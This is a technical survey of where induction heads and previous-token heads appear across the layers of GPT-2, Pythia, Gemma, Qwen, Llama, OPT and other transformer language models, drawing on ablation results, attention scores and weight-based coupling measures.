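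The best previous-token head in GPT-2 small relies on position information that earlier heads prepare. Consistent with this, *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* reports a group of early heads tied to position in GPT-2 but no such group in Gemma-2-2B, which uses rotary position embeddings. Models with learned position embeddings don't always need this preparation, though, since L0H3 in the public two-layer model can find the previous position from those embeddings alone.

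Rotary encoding makes layer 0 easier to use for previous-token heads, but it doesn't determine where the strongest one forms. Among the eight rotary models with a general ranking of previous-token heads, only Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B have their strongest one in layer 0. It is in layers 3 to 5 in the three Pythia models, and in the second half of the model in OLMo-1B, OLMoE and Qwen2.5-7B. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with learned and rotary positions at several depths. If these heads form later because the model must first prepare position information, the models with learned positions should have their strongest previous-token heads in consistently higher layers.

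## Llama, Gemma, Qwen and other larger open models

In several newer open models, the strongest induction heads are near or slightly above the middle of the network, as in GPT-2, rather than in the early layers, as in Pythia-2.8B. Some of these models also have weaker induction heads far from the middle. The evidence is limited because most scans of recent models show positions only in heatmaps, and no study lists layer numbers for models of different depths within one recent family. The positions also depend on what researchers count as induction. In Llama-2-7B, heads that copy a word and heads that copy a rule are about 15 layers apart.

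### Gemma-2-2B

Google's Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with eight heads each. Its strongest induction head, L15H0, has an induction score of 0.94 and is at relative depth 0.60. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* names three more induction heads: L17H3 (score 0.37, depth 0.68), L22H4 (score 0.35, depth 0.88) and L4H4 (score 0.33, depth 0.16).

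The last three heads may not be the next strongest. They come from a list of the 15 heads whose output differs most from a prediction based on the mix of tokens in a text, ignoring their order. Induction heads tend to rank high on this measure, but its correlation with the induction score across all heads is only 0.45, so a head with an induction score of 0.5 could be missing from the list.

The strongest head, L15H0, fits the view that induction heads sit near the middle of a model. It is about ten layers later than it would be if they sat at layer 5 or 6 in every model. The four heads span 0.72 of the model's depth, slightly more than the 0.6 expected if they were placed at random. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models that Wang measured, the five strongest heads spanned less than half the depth. Gemma's induction heads may be more spread out, or they may only appear so because the list ranks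 heads by a different measure.

The choice of test text matters for Gemma too. *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial for the Penzai software library, explains that uniformly random tokens tend to confuse the first-generation Gemma models, so it uses a repeated string of 20 random digits instead. The model predicts 5 to 10 per cent of the digits correctly in the first copy, and 80 to 100 per cent after the first four digits of the second. With only ten possible digits, one digit often has several earlier matches, so the model needs a few digits to find the right place. A head that matches several tokens in a row could do well on this test but look weaker on one where matching a single token is enough.

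### Qwen2.5 and grouped-query attention

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models also have their induction heads around the middle layers or later. Venkatesh compared three of them with three Pythia models, using random sequences that contain one pair of tokens and end by repeating the pair's first token. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B, the heads that attend most to the correct token cluster around layers 14 to 20, at relative depths 0.52 to 0.74. They cluster similarly in Qwen2.5-7B, which also has 28 layers.

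Pythia's high-scoring heads are more scattered. Venkatesh describes one dominant head in layer 8 of Pythia-160M, but no dominant layer in Pythia-1.4B or Pythia-6.9B, and more high-scoring heads as the models grow. Wang finds that the five strongest heads in Pythia-2.8B are mostly in early layers. These findings are compatible because a heatmap also shows the many weaker heads that a list of five leaves out. Together, the results suggest that Pythia's strongest heads stay in early layers while weaker ones spread out, though this interpretation relies on Venkatesh's description of the heatmaps, which doesn't include a measure of spread.

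Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention. In ordinary attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values, which reduces the memory a model needs when it generates text. If $r$ heads share each set, head $i$ computes

$$\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_i\,K_{g}^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_{g}, \qquad g = \lfloor i/r \rfloor$$

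Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two sets of keys and values in each layer, so $r$ is 6. Heads 0 to 5 share the first set, and heads 6 to 11 share the second.

Sharing keys could plausibly put several induction heads in the same layer. Once one set of shared keys carries information about the previous token, all six heads in the group can do induction if they form the right queries. But we can't tell from this which layer it would be.

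Destroying 80 per cent of the copying took far fewer head removals in Qwen2.5 than in the two larger Pythia models:

| Model | Layers | Query heads per layer | Sets of keys and values per layer | Removals for 80% damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 16 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 32 | 32 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 28 | 4 | 6 |

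These counts may not be comparable. Venkatesh notes that removing one shared set of keys and values disrupts every query head that uses it. In a separate test on keeping track of names, the five heads whose removal did the most damage in Qwen2.5-1.5B were heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which all share one set. If removals worked the same way in the induction test, six removals could have disabled up to 36 query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 42 in Qwen2.5-7B, both more than the 28 heads removed from Pythia-6.9B.

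The comparison also can't isolate the effect of grouped-query attention, because the two families differ in training data, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and training method. Venkatesh acknowledges this and calls for matched models trained with and without shared keys and values. Gemma-2-2B is a further reason for doubt, because it also uses grouped-query attention but its known induction heads range from layer 4 to layer 22.

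### Latent attention

A newer design goes further and compresses the keys and values of a whole layer. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced this multi-head latent attention in its large models. *Through the Bottleneck* examines a small model of this type with 24 layers, eight heads per layer and 114 million parameters. At each position $j$, a layer compresses the residual stream $x_j$ from 512 numbers to a vector $c_j$ of 128 numbers, from which every head $h$ builds its values and most of its keys:

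$$c_j = \operatorname{norm}(W_D\,x_j), \qquad k_j^h = \big[\,W_K^h c_j\,;\ \operatorname{RoPE}(W_R\,x_j)\,\big], \qquad v_j^h = W_V^h c_j$$

The second part of the key bypasses the compression and carries rotary position information (RoPE).

All five of the model's induction heads are in layer 12, at relative depth 0.52. The researchers suggest that sharing $c_j$ makes this grouping efficient, since the heads all need the same information from it. They tested whether $c_j$ retains the identity of the current token, among other things, but not whether it retains the identity of the previous token, which an induction head's keys need.

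The gap between these heads and the previous-token heads may be smaller than the seven layers the paper's text implies. The paper's list of the strongest heads also includes L10H6, which gives 95 per cent of its attention to the previous token. The induction heads are only two layers above L10H6 and could get their input from it.

This result comes from one training run, with no matched model that uses ordinary attention, so we can't tell whether latent attention caused the concentration. The researchers say the layer numbers may be specific to this model. After fine-tuning the model on simple children's stories, they also measured induction on 50 passages from such stories. The five heads scored only 0.19 to 0.25, below the threshold of 0.3 that some studies use on random tokens. DeepSeek-V2, the first large model with this design, has about 2,000 times as many parameters.

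### Llama and other models with 7 to 20 billion parameters

An earlier paper, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), scanned Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, and InternLM2-20B, which has 48 layers and 2,304 heads. It found high-scoring induction heads in various layers of both models, with top scores of 0.98 in Llama-3-8B. The paper shows their positions in heatmaps but gives no average layer or range, so it supports the claim that induction heads occur at several depths but doesn't show where most of them are. Llama-3-8B also uses grouped-query attention, so its results are another reason to doubt that shared keys alone confine induction heads to a narrow band of layers.

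*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that removed attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers gave each model 500 common words in random order, repeated the word at index 250, and measured the probability the model assigned to the word that had originally followed it. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the 100 heads with the highest induction scores reduced this probability from 0.071 to 0.002.

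They then removed the same number of heads from only the upper or only the lower half of the layers. In all four models, this had less effect than removing heads from the whole network. This suggests that heads in both halves contribute, since removing heads from one half should have done as much damage if that half contained all the important ones.

The scores behind this ranking probably measure something other than plain attention weight. Bajaj and colleagues report an average induction score of 0.34 across all heads in Llama-3.1-8B, with little variation between heads, but it is implausible that nearly every head gives a third of its attention to the induction target. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, only about 3 per cent of heads reached 0.3. The ranking still seems to capture something about copying, since removing random heads usually didn't have the same effect. We should be more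 cautious about reading layer positions from their heatmaps.

The same study compares each model before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Gemma-2-9B changed most, with higher induction scores in its upper layers after tuning, while Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed. If the scores are a reasonable guide, two versions of the same model with the same number of layers can differ somewhat in where induction appears.

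### Copying tokens and copying words

The usual induction head copies one token at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. They studied Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B. All four models have 32 layers, so depth can't explain differences between them.

Their test for word-copying heads uses words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which one tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens followed by "w". In a second version of the prompt, different random tokens replace the first half, so there is nothing to copy. The researchers took a head's output just before the final "w" in the first version and inserted it at the same place in the second. If "ax" then became more likely after "w", the head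 must have carried information about more than the next token, "w".

To find token-copying heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the very next token. The two scores for a head $h$ are

$$\text{token score} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(r_1 \mid h\ \text{inserted}) - P(r_1)\big], \qquad \text{concept score} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(c_2 \mid h\ \text{inserted}) - P(c_2)\big]$$

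where $r_1$ is the first of the random tokens to be copied, $c_2$ is the second token of the word, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many prompts.

Few heads score highly on both measures. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", token-copying heads attend to the word's first token, and word-copying heads attend to its last, where models tend to collect a word's meaning. Disabling the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B stopped it from copying nonsense but not from translating words. Disabling the word-copying heads damaged translation but left literal copying intact.

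The word-copying heads are mostly in early-middle layers, while the token-copying heads are more scattered and more often in late layers. In OLMo-2-7B, the four strongest word-copying heads are in layers 10, 10, 15 and 17, and three of the four strongest token-copying heads are in layers 9, 18 and 21. In Llama-2-7B, the strongest word-copying head by far is L14H1, at relative depth 0.45.

This is surprising if models need extra layers to assemble a word's meaning before any head can copy it. The test favours lower layers for word-copying heads, which may be part of the explanation. The concept score inserts a head's output at one position and measures the prediction at the next, so a head in a later layer must carry the information forward. Heads in the last layer have no later layer to do this, so their concept score is always zero. The token score measures the prediction at the position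 where the head writes, so heads in the last layer can score as highly as any other.

A head's attention pattern also doesn't fully predict its effect on the output. Across the heads of Llama-2-7B, the correlation between the token score and attention to the next token is 0.63. Ranking heads by attention and ranking them by effect would therefore select overlapping but different sets, possibly with different average layers.

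In Llama-2-7B, the location of induction heads can vary widely depending on how they are defined. The function induction heads in the table are those that Ye and colleagues found in their off-by-one addition task.

| What the heads copy | Heads in Llama-2-7B | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | L11H2 (third strongest) | 0.35 |
| Whole words | L13H23, L14H1 | 0.42, 0.45 |
| A rule, such as "add one" | six heads in layers 29–31 | 0.94–1.00 |

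The categories overlap slightly. L11H2 also gives some attention to the ends of words, and L14H1 is both the strongest word-copying head and the strongest function-vector head, which means it also carries a summary of the task. Some of OLMo-2-7B's word-copying heads had high token scores earlier in training, so a head may also change category during training.

### Matching by sound and meaning

At Anthropic, Luger and colleagues found induction heads across all layers of Claude Haiku 3.5. Those in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. Some match antonyms, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two different lists.

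One of the looser heads matches rhymes. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hasn't appeared before, so a literal induction head would have nothing to match. The researchers broke this head's inputs and outputs into features to see why it finds a match. Features are directions in the model's internal vectors that each stand for something recognisable.

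The match works as follows:

| Part of the head | Position | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| Query | "gleam" | an "-ea" sound at the end of a line |
| Key | line break after "dream" | a line break that follows an "ee" sound |
| Value | line break after "dream" | the current token is a line break |
| Output | "gleam" | predict a line break |

The values and outputs are the same as in literal induction, but the match between query and key is looser because the head compares sounds instead of tokens.

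Such a head also can't be in the lowest layers, because its key depends on two earlier steps. The model first has to represent the sound of "dream", and then an earlier head has to move that information to the line break. An induction head that matches literally needs only the second step. Previous-token heads in higher layers, which are common in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, could move information that isn't available lower down. This fits the idea that deeper models develop induction at several levels, with literal matching at the lowest.

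Feucht and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite order, since their token-copying heads are often later than their word-copying ones. But they measured which heads change the model's predictions, while Luger and colleagues looked at what heads attend to in ordinary text. Late token-copying heads may have large effects on predictions because they write close to the output. The studies also used different models, and Luger and colleagues don't give a layer for the rhyming head, so we can't check the order of the two types at matching depths.

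If heads that match more loosely are more common in middle layers, scans that count only literal matches will overstate how concentrated induction is in early layers.

### Models with more than 30 billion parameters

The largest model with published induction-head positions appears to be Meta's OPT-66B, which has 64 layers with 72 heads each. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* scanned all 4,608 heads in 2022. The small group of heads with high prefix-matching scores is in layer 31 or above, counting from 1 (relative depth 0.48 and up). More heads have high copying scores, mostly in layer 41 or above (relative depth 0.63 and up).

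Few heads do both prefix matching and copying. Induction heads could begin just below the middle of the model if they need only a high prefix-matching score, but most candidates may be nearer the top if they must also have a high copying score. The paper shows both sets of scores as heatmaps but doesn't list the heads that score high on both.

OPT-66B contradicts the claim that induction heads move into the first half of the network in large models. In the 40-layer model that Olsson and colleagues examined, most induction heads are below about layer 20. Both studies used repeated random tokens and the same two-part definition, so the difference probably comes more from the models than from the tests. Like GPT-2, OPT has learned position vectors, but these can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 lacks them and still has strong induction heads past the middle.

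The closest recent work on models of this size is about retrieval heads, which fetch a relevant detail from a long text. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) examines Google's Gemma-3-27B, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and the Allen Institute's OLMo-3.1-32B. It scores heads by how directly their output contributes to the right answer, using questions that share few words with the passage that answers them. The highest-scoring heads are in late layers in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, but are spread across a broader range of layers in OLMo-3.1-32B.

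An older score, which looks for heads that attend to the token the model then produces, also finds heads mainly in late layers in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, but it finds additional heads in early and middle layers. It measures something closer to literal copying, so the early heads may include induction heads, although the study doesn't test this.

The newer score treats each head as if it wrote straight to the output. This is more accurate near the top of a model, so the score could favour late heads. The researchers checked this in two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, by changing the activity of individual heads, and the ten most important heads were again mostly in upper layers. The late position of retrieval heads therefore seems to be real in those models, but it doesn't show where induction heads are. Retrieving an answer may depend on first working out what the question means,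 which literal induction doesn't require.

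## Which of these heads do the copying

An attention score measures where a head attends, but a model may copy just as well without a high-scoring head. GPT-2 small depends heavily on its five strongest induction heads, while GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large can mostly copy without theirs. So in those two deeper models, the layers of the top five heads are weak evidence of where copying happens. The layers of the top five are better evidence in Pythia-2.8B, which loses about two-fifths of its copying without those heads.

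### Measuring the loss of copying

To test whether a head matters, researchers switch it off and see what the model can no longer do. The simplest way is to set the head's output to zero. But later layers have adapted to the head's average output, so zeroing it can do damage unrelated to the information the head carries. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, zeroing gave noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces the output with its average instead. In Wang's version, $u_{n,t}$ is the weighted sum of values that a head gathers at position $t$ of prompt $n$. The ablation replaces it everywhere with the average over $N$ prompts of $T$ positions:

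$$u_{\text{mean}} = \frac{\sum_{n,t} u_{n,t}}{N\,T}$$

The head then writes the same vector at every position, so its output carries no information about the text.

Wang measures copying on the same kind of repeated-block prompt used to score the heads. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on its copy:

$$G = L_1 - L_2, \qquad L_b = -\frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i=1}^{n_b} \ln p_{b,i}$$

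Here $p_{b,i}$ is the probability the model gave the $i$-th of the $n_b$ tokens in block $b$, and the loss $L_b$ is in nats. GPT-2 small has an average loss of 12.61 on the first block, which it can't predict, and 0.21 on the copy, so its gain $G$ is 12.40 nats. An ablation that reduces the gain to $G'$ destroys a fraction $1 - G'/G$ of it.

### Removing the five strongest heads

Wang removed the same five heads per model whose layers we compared across the GPT-2 and Pythia families.

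| Model | Loss on the copy, intact model | Loss on the copy without the five heads | Induction gain destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 7.65 | 60.8% |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.20 | 0.62 | 4.7% |
| GPT-2 large | 0.24 | 0.59 | 3.6% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.42 | 9.11 | 63.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 7.33 | 17.34 | 60.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.41 | 5.43 | 41.3% |

GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large copy worse without the five heads, and the percentages make this damage look smaller than it is. A loss of 0.20 corresponds to a typical probability of 82 per cent for the correct token, and a loss of 0.62 corresponds to 54 per cent. The damage is much larger in GPT-2 small, where the typical probability falls from 81 per cent to about 0.05 per cent.

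The number of heads alone does not explain why the top five matter so little in GPT-2 large. Five heads are 0.7 per cent of all heads in that model, compared with 3.5 per cent in GPT-2 small, but Pythia-2.8B has even more heads than GPT-2 large and its top five matter far more. There is therefore causal evidence that the strongest heads in Pythia-2.8B's early layers matter, but no such evidence for the strongest heads in GPT-2 large's middle layers.

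Removing a single head gives a similar contrast between model families. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) zeroed the top induction head in small open models and compared the damage with that from zeroing 24 random heads. The damage was 4.25 standard deviations above the random average in Pythia-160M and 2.07 above it in Pythia-410M. In the GPT-2 models, including GPT-2 small, the effect was weak or indistinguishable from chance. GPT-2 small apparently tolerates losing one induction head but not five.

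Larger models outside these families don't all behave like GPT-2 large. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B had to judge whether inputs followed a pattern after seeing ten examples. Removing its top induction head made little difference, but removing more than three effectively stopped it from recognising the patterns. This task differs from copying a token, so the same threshold may not apply to copying.

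Removing every induction head has a more consistent effect. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), this reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing equal numbers of other heads had little effect.

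A list of five also leaves out many heads that pass a common threshold. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters have 13 to 15 heads with induction scores above 0.3. Models trained with a separate component for copying copied better but had only four such heads, so the number of high-scoring heads is a poor measure of how well a model copies.

### Backup heads

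When a model still copies after losing a head, the head may have been unimportant, or other heads may have taken over its work. *Interpretability in the Wild* found other heads taking over in GPT-2 small. When the researchers removed the three heads that did most to write a name to the output, performance on their task fell by only 5 per cent, because heads that had contributed little before now wrote the name. The researchers suspect that GPT-2 learned this from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

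GPT-2 medium's five strongest induction heads also seem to have backups. They belong to a group of 47 heads that Wang identified from the model's weights. Removing the five alone destroyed 4.7 per cent of the gain. Removing the other 42 destroyed 75.4 per cent, and removing all 47 destroyed 93.4 per cent, so the five accounted for another 18 percentage points when the others weren't there to compensate. Copying can happen in the five heads' layers, but the other 42 could be concentrated in different layers.

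### Finding connections in the weights

To find such groups, Wang first calculated how well each later head can read what each earlier head writes. The measure is the coupling coefficient, which extends a score that Elhage and colleagues introduced:

$$C = \frac{\lVert R\,W \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\,\lVert W \rVert_F}$$

For K-composition, $W$ is the earlier head's $W_{OV}$ and $R$ is the later head's $W_{QK}$. The size of a matrix, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The coefficient is 0 if the later head reads none of the directions the earlier head writes to, and it can't exceed 1.

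A head writes to several directions in the residual stream and reads from several, some more strongly than others. If $q_m$ is the share of the earlier head's squared strength in direction $m$, $p_k$ is the later head's share in direction $k$, and $\theta_{km}$ is the angle between the two directions, then

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,m} p_k\,q_m \cos^2\theta_{km}$$

The coefficient is therefore high when the directions one head writes to most strongly line up with those the other reads from most strongly. For randomly oriented heads, the average of $C^2$ is exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, where $d$ is 768, this corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036.

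For each of GPT-2 small's five strongest induction heads, the earlier head with the highest K-composition coupling is L4H11, the model's clearest previous-token head. The induction heads are in layers 5 to 7, one to three layers above L4H11. This ranking is more informative than whether a given pair is above chance, since 55 per cent of the model's head pairs are significantly above chance for K-composition.

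This ranking is good evidence because the calculation uses neither text nor attention patterns. L4H11 stands out both for where it attends and for how well the induction heads can read its output. But a high coefficient shows only that a connection is possible, not that the two heads use it on a given text.

In GPT-2 small's weights, above-chance connections are especially common between heads in layers 2 to 6 and heads one to three layers later, which fits the short gap between L4H11 and the induction heads. Wang also selected only the most exceptional connections, comparing each pair with others the same distance apart. The median distance among these was five layers, compared with four for all possible pairs, but because of how they were selected, this doesn't show that distant heads have stronger connections than near ones.

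Wang reports the top-ranked earlier head only for GPT-2 small, so we can't use the ranking to measure the gap between the two kinds of head in GPT-2 large.

### Removing a connected group

Wang drew a graph of the exceptionally strong connections between heads and used a standard algorithm to divide it into groups with many internal links. In GPT-2 small, one group of 30 heads contains L4H11 and all five of the strongest induction heads. Wang then found and removed the corresponding group in five other models.

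Removing many heads could disrupt a model whichever heads they are, so Wang compared each ablation with the removal of random sets of the same size. For some sets, Wang matched the number of heads the group has in each layer. For the others, Wang drew heads from any layer but excluded the group's own. The table gives the median result of five random sets of each kind.

| Model | Heads in the group | Share of all heads | Strongest five in the group | Gain destroyed by removing the group | Random set, matched by layer | Random set, matched by size only |
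|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 21% | 5 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 12% | 5 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 26% | 4 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 22% | 5 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 17% | 3 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 43% | 4 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The results for GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium are the most convincing, because the groups of heads are fairly small and disabling random sets did almost no damage. In GPT-2 medium, an eighth of the heads account for nearly all the copying, though the five with the highest attention scores seem dispensable.

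A figure above 100 per cent means the copy became harder to predict than the original block. Without its group, GPT-2 large had a loss of 14.73 on the first block and 15.77 on the copy, a gain of −1.04 nats, compared with 12.32 with the group intact. Some of this damage is unrelated to copying. The model's loss on ordinary text also rose by 4.8 nats, about nine times the rise in GPT-2 small, and removing random sets of heads of the same size eliminated a fifth or more of the gain.

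In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains more than half the heads in 17 of the 32 layers. A random set with the same number of heads in each layer must therefore include many of the group's heads, in this case 222 of 443. Given this overlap, it is unsurprising that removing the set destroyed 90.5 per cent of the gain. The size-matched set contained none of the group's heads and about three-quarters of the heads outside it, and removing it destroyed only 2.9 per cent. Most of those heads are clearly unnecessary for copying random tokens.

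But the size-matched set also has to take more of its heads from layers where the group has few, so it can't be used to determine whether Pythia-2.8B's copying depends on the particular heads in the group or on having enough working heads in certain layers. This is a serious gap for a question about placement. GPT-Neo-125M is so easily disrupted that its result can't be used to judge the group, and Wang doesn't count it as evidence.

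The groups also miss some important heads. In Pythia-160M, removing the five strongest induction heads destroyed 60.0 per cent of the gain, while removing only the three in the group destroyed 18.5 per cent, so at least one of the two outside the group must matter a great deal.

These ablations identify sets of heads that matter, but they don't show clearly where those sets sit. Every set in GPT-2 small spans at least eight of the 12 layers, and the set responsible for copying includes previous-token heads, induction heads and heads close to the output. Wang doesn't list which layers the heads are in for the larger models, so we can't calculate the copying set's average layer in GPT-2 medium or GPT-2 large, or check whether it rises with model depth as the average layer of the top five does.

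### The order of heads in a name-completion task

*Interpretability in the Wild* maps one circuit in GPT-2 small more exactly. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". The researchers traced the heads involved by path patching, which replaces one head's output with its output on a sentence with different names and lets the replacement affect only a chosen part of the model. Any change in the prediction must then have come through that part.

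| Role in the task | Heads | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | 2 and 4 |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | 5 and 6 |
| Heads that turn attention away from the repeated name | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | 7 and 8 |
| Heads that copy the remaining name to the output | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | 9 and 10 |

The researchers found the previous-token heads by looking for heads that affect the induction heads' keys at the word after the first "John". On average, the induction heads are 2.25 layers above the two previous-token heads, close to the gap we get from attention scores alone. In a similar search, the researchers found no heads with a significant effect on the induction heads' queries. The circuit therefore appears to use K-composition on this task, rather than the position-based mechanism that Olsson and colleagues reported in GPT-2.

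At the second "John", these induction heads attend to the word after the first "John". Instead of copying that word to the output, they signal that the name is a repeat and where it appeared before. The heads in layers 7 and 8 pass this signal on, and the heads in layers 9 and 10 then copy "Mary" rather than "John". An induction head near the last layer would be too late for this. The circuit fits the argument that induction heads form in early enough layers for later layers to use their output, but one task in one model can't show that this is why training put them there.

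Some of the last heads in the circuit also help with ordinary copying. On repeated random tokens, most of the heads that write names in this task, including the backups, directly affect the logit of the correct next token. Most of these raise it, but L10H7 and L11H10 lower it. Wang's group of heads for GPT-2 small also includes L9H6 and L9H9. Copying in this model therefore involves heads up to at least layer 9, at relative depth 0.82, while the latest of the five strongest induction heads is in layer 7.

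### How much one previous-token head matters

Removing L4H11 alone destroyed only 1.9 per cent of GPT-2 small's induction gain, even though L4H11 has the strongest K-composition link to every leading induction head. Removing the 24 other heads in its group that are not among the top five induction heads destroyed 13.5 per cent. Removing all 25 destroyed 72.9 per cent, far more than the sum of the two separate effects. Some of the 24 can evidently replace L4H11, and it can largely replace them.

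L4H11 matters more when the heads that might replace it are missing. *Interpretability in the Wild* measured how far the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's. The difference was 3.56 in the full model and about 3.1 with only the circuit's 26 heads working. Removing L4H11 from this reduced model lowered the difference to 1.75, and removing L2H2 as well lowered it to 1.31. The tasks differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Wang's, but they support the view that several previous-token heads share the work. Estimates of the gap between the two kinds of head should therefore use the whole set of previous-token heads, not just the most selective one.

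Late previous-token heads can also be essential to a task. Ye and colleagues linked previous-token heads in layers 29 to 38 of Gemma-2-9B to off-by-one addition. When they removed those heads, the model went back almost completely to giving ordinary sums.

### Induction building up over several layers

In 2024, researchers looked for induction in the residual stream as a whole, without scoring heads. They made small changes to the stream in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2 XL and measured how the effects at different tokens were correlated further on. The pattern characteristic of induction built up gradually over intermediate layers.

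If one head did nearly all the copying, we would expect a jump at its layer. In Gemma-2-2B the obvious candidate is L15H0, the strongest induction head, so a gradual rise suggests that heads in other layers contribute too. This fits the ablations, in which many heads share the copying. But the rise could also be gradual because later layers strengthen a signal that one head wrote, or because averaging over many texts smooths out a jump. The method shows at which depths the result of induction is present, but not which heads produced it.

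### Whether Pythia-160M can do induction

Venkatesh's conclusion that Pythia-160M has no working induction circuit conflicts with Wang's and Saldaña Ulloa's results. The findings differ mostly because the researchers used different prompts and compared the model's loss with different baselines.

| | Venkatesh | Wang |
|---|---|---|
| What repeats | the first token of one random pair | a block of 128 random tokens |
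| Where the loss counts | one final position | every position in the copy |
| Comparison | an even guess over the vocabulary | the same model's loss on the first block |
| Result for Pythia-160M | 7.7 nats worse | 17.2 nats better |

An even guess over Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats. Venkatesh's result therefore implies that Pythia-160M had a loss of about 18.5 nats at the final position. That is worse than an even guess, but the same model's loss was 24.6 nats in Wang's test on the first block of random tokens, which it had no way to predict. By that standard, including the pair earlier in the prompt lowered the loss in Venkatesh's test by about 6 nats. This calculation is rough, because the two tests used different prompts and Venkatesh didn't measure the model's loss without the earlier pair.

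Venkatesh also found that removing up to 20 heads caused no meaningful damage. This result adds little, because the test measures damage as a loss of advantage over an even guess, and Pythia-160M had no such advantage before any heads were removed.

A single repeated token only weakly prompts copying, even in much larger models. When Bajaj and colleagues repeated one word from a long list, Llama-3.1-8B showed only a slight preference for the word that had followed it. In a repeated block, each token gives the model more evidence, because the match with the earlier text keeps getting longer.

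Ablation results also support there being a circuit in Pythia-160M. Removing Wang's five heads raised the loss on the copy from 7.3 to 17.3, and Saldaña Ulloa found a clear effect from L4H6 alone. But the circuit works poorly on random text. The average loss of 7.3 before ablation means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of less than 0.1 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent in GPT-2 small.

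The two kinds of prompt also identify different heads as the strongest. In Venkatesh's test, the strongest induction head in Pythia-160M is in layer 8 and has a score of 0.67. In Saldaña Ulloa's test, it is L4H6, with a score of 0.98. A study that reported only the top head could place induction in this 12-layer model at relative depth 0.73 or 0.36, depending on the prompt. The evidence better supports 0.36, because removing L4H6 measurably damages copying.

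## How placement varies when depth is held fixed

Models with the same number of layers can have induction heads at quite different layers. A difference between a shallow model and a deep one is therefore evidence about the effect of depth only if it is larger than the differences among models of equal depth. In 12-layer models, the average layer of the strongest induction heads varies by two to three layers. GPT-2's shift between 12 and 36 layers is far larger than that, but Pythia's departure from a constant relative depth is only slightly larger.

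### Four models with 12 layers of 12 heads

The induction heads of the first three models below come from Wang, and those of the fourth come from Xu.

| Model | Training text | Induction heads | Mean layer | Most selective previous-token head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | the Pile | L4H6, L4H10, L5H0, L5H6, L8H2 | 5.2 | L3H2 |
| GPT-2 small | web pages linked from Reddit | L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2, L7H10 | 6.0 | L4H11 |
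| GPT-Neo-125M | the Pile | L6H1, L6H6, L8H0, L8H1, L8H8 | 7.2 | none reported |
| GPT-2-style, 124M | FineWeb, a web text dataset | L7H4, L8H5, L8H6, L8H8, L8H10 | 7.8 | L6H9 |

The first three means span 2.0 layers, and all four span 2.6.

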